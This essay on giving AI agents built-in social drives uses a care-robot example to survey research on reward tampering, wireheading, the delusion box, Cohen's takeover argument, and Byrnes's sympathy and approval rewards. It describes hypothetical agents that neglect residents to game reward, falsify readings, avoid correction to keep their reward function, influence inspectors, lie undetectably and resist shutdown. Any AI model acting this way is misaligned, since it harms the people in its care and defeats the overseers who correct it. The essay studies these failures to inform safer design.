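| The expression itself | It gives a resident a drug that relaxes the face but leaves the pain |
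| Attention | It points its camera at the window while a resident cries |

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the first case as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward that the state of the world would produce, r is the reward the agent observes, and d is a "self-delusion function" that maps ř to r. If the agent hasn't tampered with its sensor, d leaves the reward unchanged. If it has modified the sensor to always report 1, d returns 1 whatever ř is.

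If the reward counts the fall in each drive separately, the robot could use its control over w to avoid the penalty for a resident's growing hunger and still collect the reward for relieving it. It could set w to 0 while the resident's energy sinks from 0 to −0.5, then return w to 0.5 before serving dinner, which would earn it 12.5. It could repeat this every day, and would earn the most from the residents it starved most regularly. Designers could prevent this by calculating reward from the total drive, because raising w again would then incur a penalty of 12.5. But under that rule, the robot would immediately gain 12.5 by setting w to 0 beside a hungry resident.

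There is no sharp line between interfering with the other person's expression and interfering with the person. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that sympathy gives people some motivation to put unhappy people into machines that would feed them pleasant experiences, or to slip antidepressants into their drinks, against their wishes. These acts would really make the person feel better, so they count as help under the coupling formula. Byrnes thinks people mostly refrain because Approval Reward pushes the other way, but the formula has no term for it.

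Residents can manipulate the signal too. Byrnes notes that if someone cares about your feelings, you have a reason to feel, or fake, whatever gets you the most from them. If a resident exaggerates pain to get company, the robot has a good reason to adjust the model it uses to read expressions. To an observer, that adjustment could look much like tampering.

### Looking away

Byrnes lists five ways people can quiet their sympathy without editing anything. The simplest is not to think about the sufferer at all. People can also fail to see the sufferer as a person, for example by attending to a deformity rather than the face, or by thinking of the sufferer as an automaton. In Byrnes's model, this keeps the brain from setting the flag that marks a thought as being about another person. If the sufferer comes to seem like an enemy, the suffering starts to seem good. If the sufferer merely seems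 unimportant, sympathy weakens but does not vanish, because the bodily arousal that a person provokes multiplies it. Finally, people can come to feel that the sufferer is doing fine.

These routes correspond fairly closely to the places where the robot could interfere. Seeing someone as unimportant lowers w, seeing them as an enemy makes it negative, and deciding that they are fine changes the reading of D_other. A robot would need access to its own software to do the same directly, but one with humanlike motivation might do so indirectly by choosing what to look at and think about.

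Byrnes thinks people have a motive to find these five ways, since each brings relief. For him, the real puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, since people enjoy imagining themselves as obviously compassionate. Anxiety also pulls people's attention back to the problem against their will, and love and a general drive to think about others may help. A robot with only the coupling formula would have none of these to hold its attention on the resident.

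### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of very intelligent agent would deceive themselves if they had the chance. They imagined a delusion box, a device that every observation passes through on its way to the agent. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it to output any observations the agent chooses.

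They start with a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward at each moment lies between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r̄ the average reward it would expect in a world with the box if it didn't use it. Then, per moment:

- Using the box is worth more than P × 1, because a working box delivers the maximum reward.
- Not using it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if everything goes perfectly in the worlds without a box.

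The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when P, its confidence that the box exists, exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is what honest work brings in on average. The threshold is about 67 per cent when r̄ is 0.5 and about 91 per cent when r̄ is 0.9, so doing better at honest work raises the threshold but doesn't remove it.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking to reach a goal and an agent seeking to predict its observations would also use the box. Only an agent seeking knowledge would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations and so stop seeing the world, while the reward-seeker only has to replace its reward and still sees everything else. Like the reward-seeker, a care robot that had falsified its reading of a resident's pain might still know that the resident was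 in pain.

They then let the world rewrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. In the case they work out, the agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives a reward of 0. Once the agent has set the box to deliver 1, its reward is 1 as long as it keeps its program and 0 otherwise. An agent whose only task was to preserve its own code would receive the same rewards, so the two behave identically.

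This result depends on strong assumptions. The agents are idealised and no computer could run them, and the survival argument concerns an agent that already knows its environment completely. The true reward must also still reach the agent through another part of its observations. Ring and Orseau think the conclusion holds more generally under reasonable circumstances, but they present "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments about the delusion box are formal in style but are not complete proofs.

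The result also doesn't carry over directly to a homeostatic agent. Ring and Orseau's agent receives a reward of 1 at every moment it survives. A homeostatic agent whose drive is already at zero receives no reward, just as it would if someone switched it off without warning. This reward rule alone gives it no reason to stay on. It would have a reason if its designers also rewarded it for staying in working order, as advocates of vulnerable machines would probably want.

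A coupled robot that had falsified only its readings of other people would still have to look after its own battery and joints, so in practice it would help only those it needed. It might also have an incentive to keep people away from its software. If a technician restored the accurate reading while the resident's energy was at −0.5, the robot's drive would jump by 0.125, giving it a penalty of 12.5. The penalty would grow with continued neglect, reaching 50 if the resident's energy had fallen to −1.

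### Changing the rule and changing its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering that need different remedies. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward, as the robot does when it changes a set point or sets w to zero. It can also feed the unchanged function false information, such as readings from a rewritten gauge, the look of a drugged person's face, or images from a camera pointed at the window.

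Their example of the first kind is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, so a diamond should earn 1 point and a rock should lose 1, but the program starts with these values reversed. A user standing on the grid corrects them if the agent passes by. The grid also has two squares on which the agent can flip the values itself. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does best by making both values positive and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

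The remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. A robot with w = 0.5 that considers setting w to 0 would predict what would then happen to the residents and score that outcome with w still at 0.5, so being easier to satisfy later would not raise the plan's score.

Such an agent can plan in one of two ways. The first kind of agent foresees that its later self will act on whatever reward function it then has, so it has a reason to protect its present one. On the grid, it protects a mistaken reward function by avoiding the user, and so it gathers rocks. The second kind plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or flip the values, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. A care robot of the first kind would protect its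 concern for residents, including any mistakes its designers made in specifying that concern. A care robot of the second kind would let the staff correct it, but it would also have no reason to stop an intruder from setting w to zero.

Everitt and colleagues derive these results from assumptions about how the reward function relates to the world:

- It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the robot's w, the robot might change it to win their trust.
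- It gives the agent no information about what will happen next. Otherwise an agent might alter it to see how the user reacts. Only the first version of the agent needs this assumption.
- It rewards states of the world, whatever reward function the agent has at the time.

The last assumption could fail for a machine built around its own feelings. Suppose its goal is to have a low drive, as measured by whatever set points and weights apply at the time. The machine could then achieve its goal by changing the set points, even if it judges that plan by its present reward function. Man and Damasio's first rule, to feel good, comes close to such a goal if a designer takes it literally.

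False information needs a separate remedy, because a reward function will reward a false reading of zero pain just as it would a true one. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its own lens remembers taping it there, so it doesn't come to believe that it has a diamond. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and observations at least sometimes reveal how the task is going. Even then, Everitt and colleagues claim only to remove the incentive to tamper. Choosing a good reward function remains an open problem.

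### Valuing the resident instead of the reading

These remedies support the main reply to the whole worry. If an agent values the state of the world and not the reading that represents it, a false reading is worthless to it and may even be harmful. Suppose the robot predicts that if it falsifies the hungry resident's reading, it will stop bringing meals and the resident's condition will fall from −0.5 to −1. An agent that values the reading would count this as a gain of 12.5, but one that values the resident's condition would count it as a loss of 100 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 37.5. The second agent would refuse for much the same reason that a parent would refuse a pill that made them believe their missing child was safe at home.

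The same reasoning applies to the weight w. The robot would avoid setting it to zero because, by its present standards, the neglect that would follow is bad. This is Omohundro's argument that rational systems protect their goals, applied to an agent's drives.

The reply assumes that the agent has come to value the resident. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent which learns its goal from observations can never tell whether the goal is the reward itself or what the reward represents. When designers send a large reward because something in the world has pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this. A care robot could likewise learn either that residents' comfort matters or that a low number on the pain monitor matters, and both ideas fit its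 experience equally well as long as the monitor works.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the six assumptions behind the argument. In plainer words, they are:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no large initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
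- It can find out cheaply which hypothesis is right.
- Anything that no theoretical argument rules out is probably possible for an agent with enough different actions available.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

The experiment in the fourth assumption could be as simple as covering the pain monitor once while a resident is in pain. If the robot's reward comes through the monitor, it will depend on the monitor's reading rather than the resident's pain, and the robot will have evidence for the wrong hypothesis. Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term would then take control of anything that might interfere with its reward, which would kill everyone. Language models have already gamed the scores that developers train them on, but Cohen's conclusion is about agents capable of taking over the world,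 and he doesn't expect merely human-level AI to behave this way.

Some of these assumptions are easier to avoid than others. Cohen says that an agent that has only played chess would probably think its goal was to win at chess, because a physical world with a computer in it is a much more complicated explanation of its rewards. This doesn't protect a care robot, which already has to understand the physical world to do its work. An agent that plans only a short way ahead might also decide the experiment is not worth running, because it would use up much of the time the agent cares about.

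People are an obvious counterexample to the idea that clever learners end up pursuing the reward signal. Someone can correctly predict that a drug would feel better than anything they have ever done and still refuse to take it. Cohen's answer is that many human goals are built into the brain rather than learned from reward, so there is no signal about those goals to interfere with.

This seems to favour coupling, because the programmer writes the concern for others directly into the reward function and the robot doesn't have to infer that distress matters. But the robot still has to estimate a resident's distress, D_other, from observation, and the problem of message and meaning returns in that estimate. Cohen also thinks that the remedy Everitt and colleagues offer for false inputs works only in an environment known in advance, and no designer could describe a nursing home completely.

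### When drives conflict

A conflict between drives does not by itself give an agent a reason to tamper with its reward function. When a hungry robot keeps its energy instead of giving it to an equally hungry partner, its current reward function already includes the partner's hunger. Setting w, the weight on that hunger, to zero would not improve the outcome as measured by the current function.

A problem arises when one of the agent's drives is to reduce its own distress. People want a suffering friend to get better, and they also want their own unpleasant feeling to stop. Helping serves both wishes, but looking away stops the feeling faster. In Byrnes's account, a thought wins out if it seems appealing at the moment, and the thought of doing something else brings immediate relief, so a person who sincerely values a friend's welfare can still look away.

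The incentive for a robot to silence an internal alarm is probably strongest when it cannot help. Suppose the robot values a resident's real condition but also earns 20 units for silencing an alarm that its designers added to make it more like a feeling creature. If it could relieve the resident's pain, silencing the alarm might lead to worse outcomes that lose it more than 20 units. If nothing can relieve the pain, the robot gains 20 units by silencing the alarm and loses nothing in that resident's case. But the alarm will then also be off for the next resident, whom the robot could have helped. A far-sighted robot would take that into account, but one that acts on immediate relief would not.

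### When the agent keeps learning

An agent may judge its plans by the right values today and still lose those values later. Byrnes holds that a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. If the pain monitor fails one night and reads zero, the robot receives reward for whatever it was doing. If the monitor stays broken, residents' comfort stops predicting reward, and the robot gradually loses its learned interest in their comfort. The robot's refusal to plan any tampering doesn't prevent this loss, because the monitor failed without any such plan.

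Byrnes describes how the brain may avoid a simple form of this problem. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that is nearby and out of sight. If only the sight of a spider caused punishment, closing your eyes would bring relief, and you would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. He thinks the reward system generalises from the seen spider to the hidden one, so believing that a spider is nearby keeps producing real punishment and the fear doesn't fade. A designer could copy this by making the robot's drive respond to its belief that a resident is suffering, whether or not the resident is in view. The robot would then have to change its belief to get relief, which is harder than turning its camera away, though people show that it is possible.

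A far-sighted agent could also foresee the drift. It might maintain the monitor to protect its future values, as a person might avoid a drug because of what it would make them want. For more certainty, it could stop its values from changing at all. That would protect its concern for residents, but it would also prevent staff from correcting any mistakes in that concern. Cohen expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason, because it makes advanced agents more capable. The argument from goal preservation is therefore more convincing for an agent that controls its own learning than for one whose values change with every new reward.

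Addiction changes the system that regulates a creature's internal states without any decision to change it. Keramati and colleagues (2017) modelled cocaine addiction as a homeostatic disorder. The opponent-process theory, which *From concepts to treatment* counts among the most influential accounts of addiction, describes a similar process. At first people take a drug because it feels good. With repeated use, the brain's reward and stress systems adapt to counteract the drug, and people come to take it mainly to relieve the bad state this adaptation causes. *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision* reproduces this pattern in ASIMOV, a simulated foraging animal. Its reward circuit adjusts to repeated stimulation, so the reward weakens and withdrawal gets worse.

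If a machine with fixed set points overwrites its reading of a resident's distress with zero, the effect doesn't wear off, and no withdrawal gives the machine a reason to regret the change. A machine whose set points adapt could have a different problem. After months among people in constant moderate pain, it might come to register that level as normal and stop responding to it, even though neither the machine nor anyone else had tampered with its settings.

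### Who pays for a false reading

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less to gain from falsifying an observation if it also needs that observation in order to act. This restraint disappears if the reward function uses a separate observation. Their point suggests that a coupled agent may have a stronger incentive to falsify one kind of reading than the other, when comparing its readings of itself with its readings of others, though neither they nor Ring and Orseau make this inference.

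A robot that falsifies its battery reading soon breaks down. If it instead falsifies its reading of a resident's pain, it keeps running, perhaps a little longer than before because it makes fewer trips. Making a robot vulnerable therefore gives it a reason to keep its readings of its own condition accurate, but not its readings of anyone else's.

Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* contains an example that fits this asymmetry, although he uses it for another purpose. He concedes that an agent which values the world needs an accurate model of it, but replies that agents with bad models will have much simpler failures than wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. That mistake hurts the person who makes it, but when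 a care robot mistakes agony for contentment, the resident suffers rather than the robot.

The same restraint applies to a robot's readings of the people it depends on. A robot that needs its technician has a practical reason to keep its reading of the technician's exhaustion accurate, because a technician who collapses can't repair it. It has no such reason with a resident. The internal "health" variable in Damasio's patent also lacks this protection, because the robot can restore the number by editing it without causing any part of itself to fail.

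The restraint has limits even for the robot's own body. Everitt and colleagues mention a 1950s experiment in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains and did so until they forgot to eat and sleep. The prospect of eventual harm to their bodies didn't stop them. A cleverer agent might avoid the harm altogether if, like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, it falsified only the copy of the gauge that feeds its reward and kept an accurate copy for deciding when to charge. The asymmetry is therefore clearest in a fairly simple agent that uses one gauge for both purposes.

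Securing a robot's bodily needs also removes the penalty for false readings of its own state. If the building charges the robot automatically, its energy gauge can be wrong for years without consequence. The robot has little to gain by falsifying the gauge, since its energy is already at the set point, but it also has no practical need to keep it accurate. If it reads residents' expressions through its own internal states, as some of Yoshida and Man's agents did, errors in sensing its own body could lead it to misread theirs. Once it no longer needs the technician, it also has no practical reason to read the technician honestly.

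Designers could add a penalty, for example by having nurses examine residents independently and cutting the robot's power when its pain readings are too low. The robot would then have a reason to measure pain accurately, but also a reason to influence the nurses' reports or find another source of power. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, and an inspection scheme would probably have the same weakness. An agent that already values the residents' condition would need such a penalty least, because it needs accurate readings to help them.

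## Theory of built-in social drives in an increasingly capable agent

An agent with a built-in social drive can secure its own needs without losing its reason to help. Its designers still have to ask what the drive will lead it to do once it is far more capable than the agent they tested. They might not need to build in the drive at all if concern for others developed by itself in any agent that learns from reward. A care robot that started with only its own needs would then acquire that concern anyway, and might keep it after an upgrade that made it more capable.

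### Whether empathy comes by default

Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and AI, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy develops by itself. An animal's brain builds a detailed model of the world but receives only sparse reward signals, such as pain or the taste of sugar. Because it can't experience every situation, it learns a reward model, which estimates how good a new situation is from its similarity to earlier ones. "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" probably produce similar patterns of brain activity, because both involve pain. The reward model may then rate someone else's pain as bad too, even if the underlying reward function is purely selfish.

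To avoid this overlap, the brain would need two versions of every concept, one for itself and one for others. Millidge thinks this would take at least twice the storage and data. He suggests that larger models might therefore have wider empathy, although they might also draw finer distinctions.

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that brains learn to tell similar things apart all the time. Tofu and feta look alike, but loving tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. A child who has never seen feta might expect to like it because it looks like tofu, but only until tasting it. In the same way, a baby who loves hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But the baby doesn't feel that hug, so its brain soon learns the difference.

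Byrnes also gives an example with a cookie, which shows how the correction works. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an estimate V of how good a situation is and adjusts it to what follows. In its simplest form the rule is

V_new = V + α(R − V)

where R is the reward that arrives and α is the learning rate. Suppose the agent values its own cookie at 10 and, because of the overlap, a friend's cookie at 2. Its own cookie brings a reward of 10, so that estimate stays where it is. The friend's cookie brings the agent nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate loses a tenth of its value each time the friend eats, falling from 2 to 1.8 and then 1.62. After 20 occasions it has fallen to 2 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.24.

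This calculation treats the two cookies as unrelated, which is unfair to Millidge, whose argument depends on what they share. Suppose the agent instead values a cookie by adding the values of two features, "someone is eating a cookie", worth 2, and "the eater is me", worth 8. A friend's cookie still lowers the value of the shared feature. But the agent's own next cookie is then better than it expected, so it raises both values again. If the agent and its friend take turns, the friend's cookie is worth about 0.7 after 20 rounds and about 0.03 after 100. The shared feature slows the loss considerably but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can eventually attribute all of the reward to "the eater is me".

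Millidge's better reply, in the discussion of his essay, is that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He thinks that where empathy survives, the brain may pass the signal to other mechanisms, which turn it into pleasure at a friend's joy or an enemy's misfortune. He agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove the default effect, and offers it as "a natural hook" that designers could strengthen through training. Byrnes also accepts that the overlap in meaning lasts, and that evolved social instincts may use it. They still disagree about how much empathy arises by default, but on either view an adult's concern for others needs more than this overlap to last.

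Growing security would probably weaken the default effect further. Millidge expects empathy to be strongest between similar agents, and he notes that an AGI in a data centre would have a very different existence from a creature with one small brain that nobody can copy. A robot that never runs low on power would have even less in common with a hungry resident.

### Kindness as a habit that pays

A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* suggests that a special mechanism may be unnecessary in a very social environment, because other people's wellbeing predicts one's own. Under the cookie rule, if a friend who has eaten usually shares something worth 2 to the agent, the estimate stays at 2 as long as the sharing continues. Once the agent has plenty of its own food and the gifts are worth nothing to it, R drops to 0 and the estimate decays as before, so this kind of care lasts only while the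 agent depends on others.

Matthew Barnett argues in the same discussion that people turn such lessons into principles. In a society with working laws, most people learn that hurting others is against their own interests, and they come to believe it is wrong, which keeps them from changing their conduct the moment circumstances change. Byrnes answers that people don't do this with other useful habits. It is usually wise to wear shoes that fit and to use a bookmark, but nobody feels wicked for doing otherwise when there is a good reason. He didn't drive as a child, because it was illegal and dangerous, and started without a second thought when he was old enough. He thinks habits become moral when people we admire will judge us for them, and that this points to an inborn drive to win their respect. Barnett agrees that only some habits become moral, and suggests they are the ones that help people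 trust each other. An agent that no longer needed anyone's trust would then have little use for these habits.

Culture might partly make up for a machine's lack of innate social drives. In the comments on Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), one reader points out that few people before the eighteenth century objected to slavery, and that the wide compassion some people now feel came more from reasoning and reading than from instinct. Language models are trained on the same books, and Byrnes replies that he considers today's models basically fine, mainly because they imitate human writing. But he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence on later systems, and he thinks people's wish to absorb a culture itself comes from innate drives. If he is right on both points, a machine that learns mostly from reward would need a similar drive to absorb culture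 before it could benefit much from it.

### Sympathy with more power

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) applies Byrnes's theory to machines and assumes that someone has to write the drive. It considers what would happen if developers put Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into a powerful AGI with brain-like algorithms. Byrnes would leave out the hostile counterparts, Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting for each person permanently at "friend". A machine without spite could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim. His one doubt about leaving out spite is that the circuit reads other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, so an agent incapable of spite might fail to recognize it in others.

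Sympathy Reward doesn't fade as the agent gains power, but the ways of earning it change. A robot that can only fetch things will bring a sad resident tea and a blanket. A superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could find much more effective methods. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or killing everybody and filling the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He doesn't consider this the worst possible future, but he wants people to be able to go on living normal lives if they would like to.

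Yoshida and Man's coupling formula has a safeguard that Sympathy Reward lacks. A resident's drive can't fall below zero, so once the resident is at the set point, the robot gets no reward for adding pleasure. The robot could still override the resident's wishes to keep them at the set point.

Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to restrain sympathy, as he thinks it does in people, where the wish to be well thought of develops into pride, a self-image, and respect for what others want. He would therefore give a machine both the sympathy and approval rewards, though he finds the effects of Approval Reward hard to reason about and the effects of combining the two even harder.

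### Getting the balance right

Byrnes works through the difficult points as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist says that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward leads to imposed bliss and an extremely weak one does nothing, so there should be a range of strengths in between at which it matters without overriding everything else. The pessimist mostly accepts this but points out that nobody knows where that range is.

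The range may also move as the agent becomes more capable. In this made-up example, the care robot earns s units of reward for each unit of pleasure a resident feels. A friendly visit gives the resident 3 units of pleasure and costs the robot 1 unit of reward. Imposing bliss gives the resident P units, but costs the robot 20 units of pride because it overrides the resident's wishes. The robot behaves well if two conditions hold:

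- It bothers to visit, so 3s > 1, or s > 0.33.
- It prefers visiting to imposing bliss, so 3s − 1 > sP − 20, or s < 19/(P − 3).

| Pleasure the robot can impose (P) | Values of s at which it behaves well |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 to 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.33 to 0.70 |
| 60 or more | None |

With s set to 1, a robot that has only mild sedatives passes every test, but it fails once it learns to produce a state worth 30. If that state is worth 60, no setting of s works, even though the robot's sympathy and pride are as strong as before. The optimist's argument shows that a good setting exists for a given set of options, but not that the same setting stays good as the options grow.

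Designers could avoid this result by capping the amount of pleasure that counts, or by making the loss of pride grow with the size of the intrusion. They could also forbid imposed bliss outright. But Byrnes's pessimist worries that an agent that wants both to create hedonium and to follow society's norms might gradually shift the norms until they permit hedonium, perhaps without intending to. The optimist replies that the agent's pride could depend on long-term effects, so an agent that cares about respecting people would notice what it was doing to their culture and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to consider this problem unsolvable in principle, but that it could easily happen in practice.

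### Whether good conduct depends on getting caught

Approval Reward can restrain sympathy only if it keeps working when people can no longer catch or punish the agent. Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether it would. The pessimistic argument he describes starts from the theory that people act mostly to gain prestige. A superintelligence with that motive could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more than is humanly possible now.

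The pessimist's other example is Byrnes's own honesty. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. He imagines this only because it could really happen. A sufficiently capable agent could think of lies that nobody could discover, and nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation between agents of similar power, who can catch and shame one another, but can't make a superintelligence treat people well. Hart gave approximate equality as a reason for people to accept rules, and the pessimist suspects that people's consciences depend on it too.

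The optimist answers that pride often isn't a means to anything. Some people try to live up to how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them, without planning to brainwash that figure into liking them. On the honesty example, the optimist notes that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind it, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. Fear of disapproval would produce roughly the opposite pattern. The optimist concludes that Byrnes cares about being honest and correct because that is part of how he sees himself.

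This is one person's introspection, and Byrnes says his experience may not be typical. The distinction still matters, because an agent that only feared getting caught would behave well until it had a good enough plan to avoid detection.

The pessimist then makes the weaker claim that pride needs at least occasional contact with real approval and real shame. People do become unhinged in isolation, or with unchecked power over others. The optimist doubts that this is as universal as the proverb about absolute power suggests, and cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades and stayed fairly sane and humble. Even if people need such contact, the need may depend on an adjustable setting in the brain that designers could choose differently for a machine. Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but that "it's not automatic" and happens only in a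 certain kind of setup.

### Where the pride comes from

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, he admires people who think highly of wine, so he takes it up and enjoys their approval, real or imagined. In the "desire-first" way, he already loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then takes pride in being someone they would admire.

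Byrnes thinks the person-first way is risky for a machine. Suppose developers make an AGI want the approval of a supervisor called Hugh. Only some of the occasions when Hugh approves involve honesty, but all of them involve Hugh expressing approval. The AGI is therefore likely to learn to make a good impression on Hugh, by lying if necessary. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because it directly affects how Hugh reacts.

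Byrnes has more hope for the desire-first approach. An agent that hates confusion and delights in understanding might come to take pride in explaining things truthfully. He recognises his own temperament here and admits that this may be part of the appeal.

Byrnes thinks pride in compassion can develop by a similar route. People all learn from experience that it is good to have compassionate people around, so they come to admire compassion and then to take pride in showing it. He doesn't apply this to machines that have secured their needs, but it suggests a use for early vulnerability. A robot that had never benefited from anyone's compassion might not come to admire it, whereas one that had depended on a patient technician might learn to admire patience and take pride in being patient. That proud self-image might outlast the dependence, but only if it kept earning reward of its own.

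Byrnes's pessimist finds the arrangement terrifying, because it depends on several mechanisms interacting in a roundabout way and would have to survive new technology, self-modification and unprecedented power. Byrnes doesn't propose relying on it for an AGI that runs the world. He would prefer an AGI that works out how to protect people from dangerous AI and then discusses the options with them. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. The AGI has to care about the future enough to work on what matters, but not so much that it tries to escape human control and deal with the danger itself.

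### The updating dilemma

Any built-in drive has to mark situations as good or bad. A care robot might have a detector for signs of distress, and learn from it to dislike whatever tends to go with distress. Byrnes sees a dilemma in how long this learning should continue.

If the robot keeps learning from the detector, its desires match the detector's output more and more closely, including the detector's mistakes. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this over-sculpting. For example, when human feedback is part of the reward, an AGI could secure good feedback by kidnapping the families of the people giving the feedback. A more capable agent will find more of these exploits.

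If the robot stops learning from the detector, its desires stay the same while its understanding of the world keeps changing, so the meaning of those desires drifts, a problem called under-sculpting. Suppose an AGI has learned to value being helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom it could talk out of their faith. Some of its associations with helpfulness favor doing so and others weigh against it. A person would consider the question from several angles and keep consulting their social instincts. An AGI that can no longer consult the drive might form a preference almost at random. It might also replace its confused old concept with new ones that have no value attached, and become indifferent. A more capable agent will run into such cases more often because it invents and rethinks more.

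Human compassion seems to avoid part of this problem. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being called Omega who offers him a series of deals that nobody will ever hear about. On the first day, pressing a button puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him, and saves 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, the button destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and gets his spouse a small bubble tea. He would press the first button and refuse the last, whereas a simple reinforcement learner that kept profiting from secret harm would learn that secret harm is fine.

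His explanation is that the brain's detector for other people learns only when someone is present. At other times it keeps working but doesn't update, so harming someone far away still feels bad, and getting away with it doesn't weaken the feeling. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he corrects the emphasis. The decisive feature is that the reward responds to the belief that the aliens are happy or suffering. Pausing the updates doesn't make anyone nice, and by itself it produces things like phobias.

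One commenter on the earlier essay thinks at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep pressing the button, and that the police and people's dependence on each other do more than compassion to keep the rest behaving well. Byrnes largely agrees. He cites human kindness to show that such a motive is possible, and makes no claim about how common it is.

Faced with the dilemma, he leans towards letting the agent keep learning, as people do, and trusting it to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. He would also delay some of the strain by having the AGI advise people before it deploys radical new technology. This helps only partly, because an agent can upset its own concepts just by doing philosophy.

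### Reflection and self-repair

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, is more doubtful about kindness in machines. He argues that kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, but that a reputation for honesty or a mind that partners could inspect would also serve this purpose. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how long patience lasts and how people guard against cheats, and each of these could be different in a very different mind. People may feel one another's pain only because they model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves. A machine with a different architecture could respond to the same training without developing empathy.

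These arguments are reasons not to wait for kindness to emerge from training. They are weaker against a drive that someone writes deliberately, although the designer would still have to get the details right. Soares's remaining argument is that a capable agent will notice and resolve its internal conflicts, and that small differences in how it does so can lead to very different conduct. This applies to both emergent kindness and a deliberately written drive.

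He gives the example of an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A person who noticed a similar inconsistency in themselves might decide to care about distant people as well, but the AI might resolve it by getting rid of its niceness. The stronger motive doesn't always prevail, either. Someone who loves mocking their opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it may think it over and stop. Similarly, sympathy could be a care robot's strongest motive and the robot could still reject it on reflection.

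Soares grants that each of his examples is implausible on its own, and nobody has observed an agent of the relevant kind reflecting on its drives. A built-in drive is also better protected than a habit, because if the AI drops its concern for distant people but leaves its reward function alone, it will still feel bad when it believes they are suffering, and this may bring the concern back. Byrnes expects his proposals to survive self-modification if they work at all, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

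### Machines as mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known proposal for a built-in drive. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports the argument Hinton made at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. Hinton expects any smart AI to quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, so people can't count on dominating it. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, so he wants developers to give AI maternal instincts. He says most superintelligent mothers wouldn't want to remove the instinct "because they don't want us to die".

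This last step applies Omohundro's argument that rational systems protect their goals to care. It assumes the instinct is already there and aimed at the right thing, and Hinton only says "most". According to Entrepreneur, he also said he didn't know how to build such an instinct. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, sees the idea as a simplified version of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his plan to hardwire AI systems so they can pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans. Byrnes thinks talk of AI loving humanity makes little difference to the engineering, because love in the brain works on essentially the same principles as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

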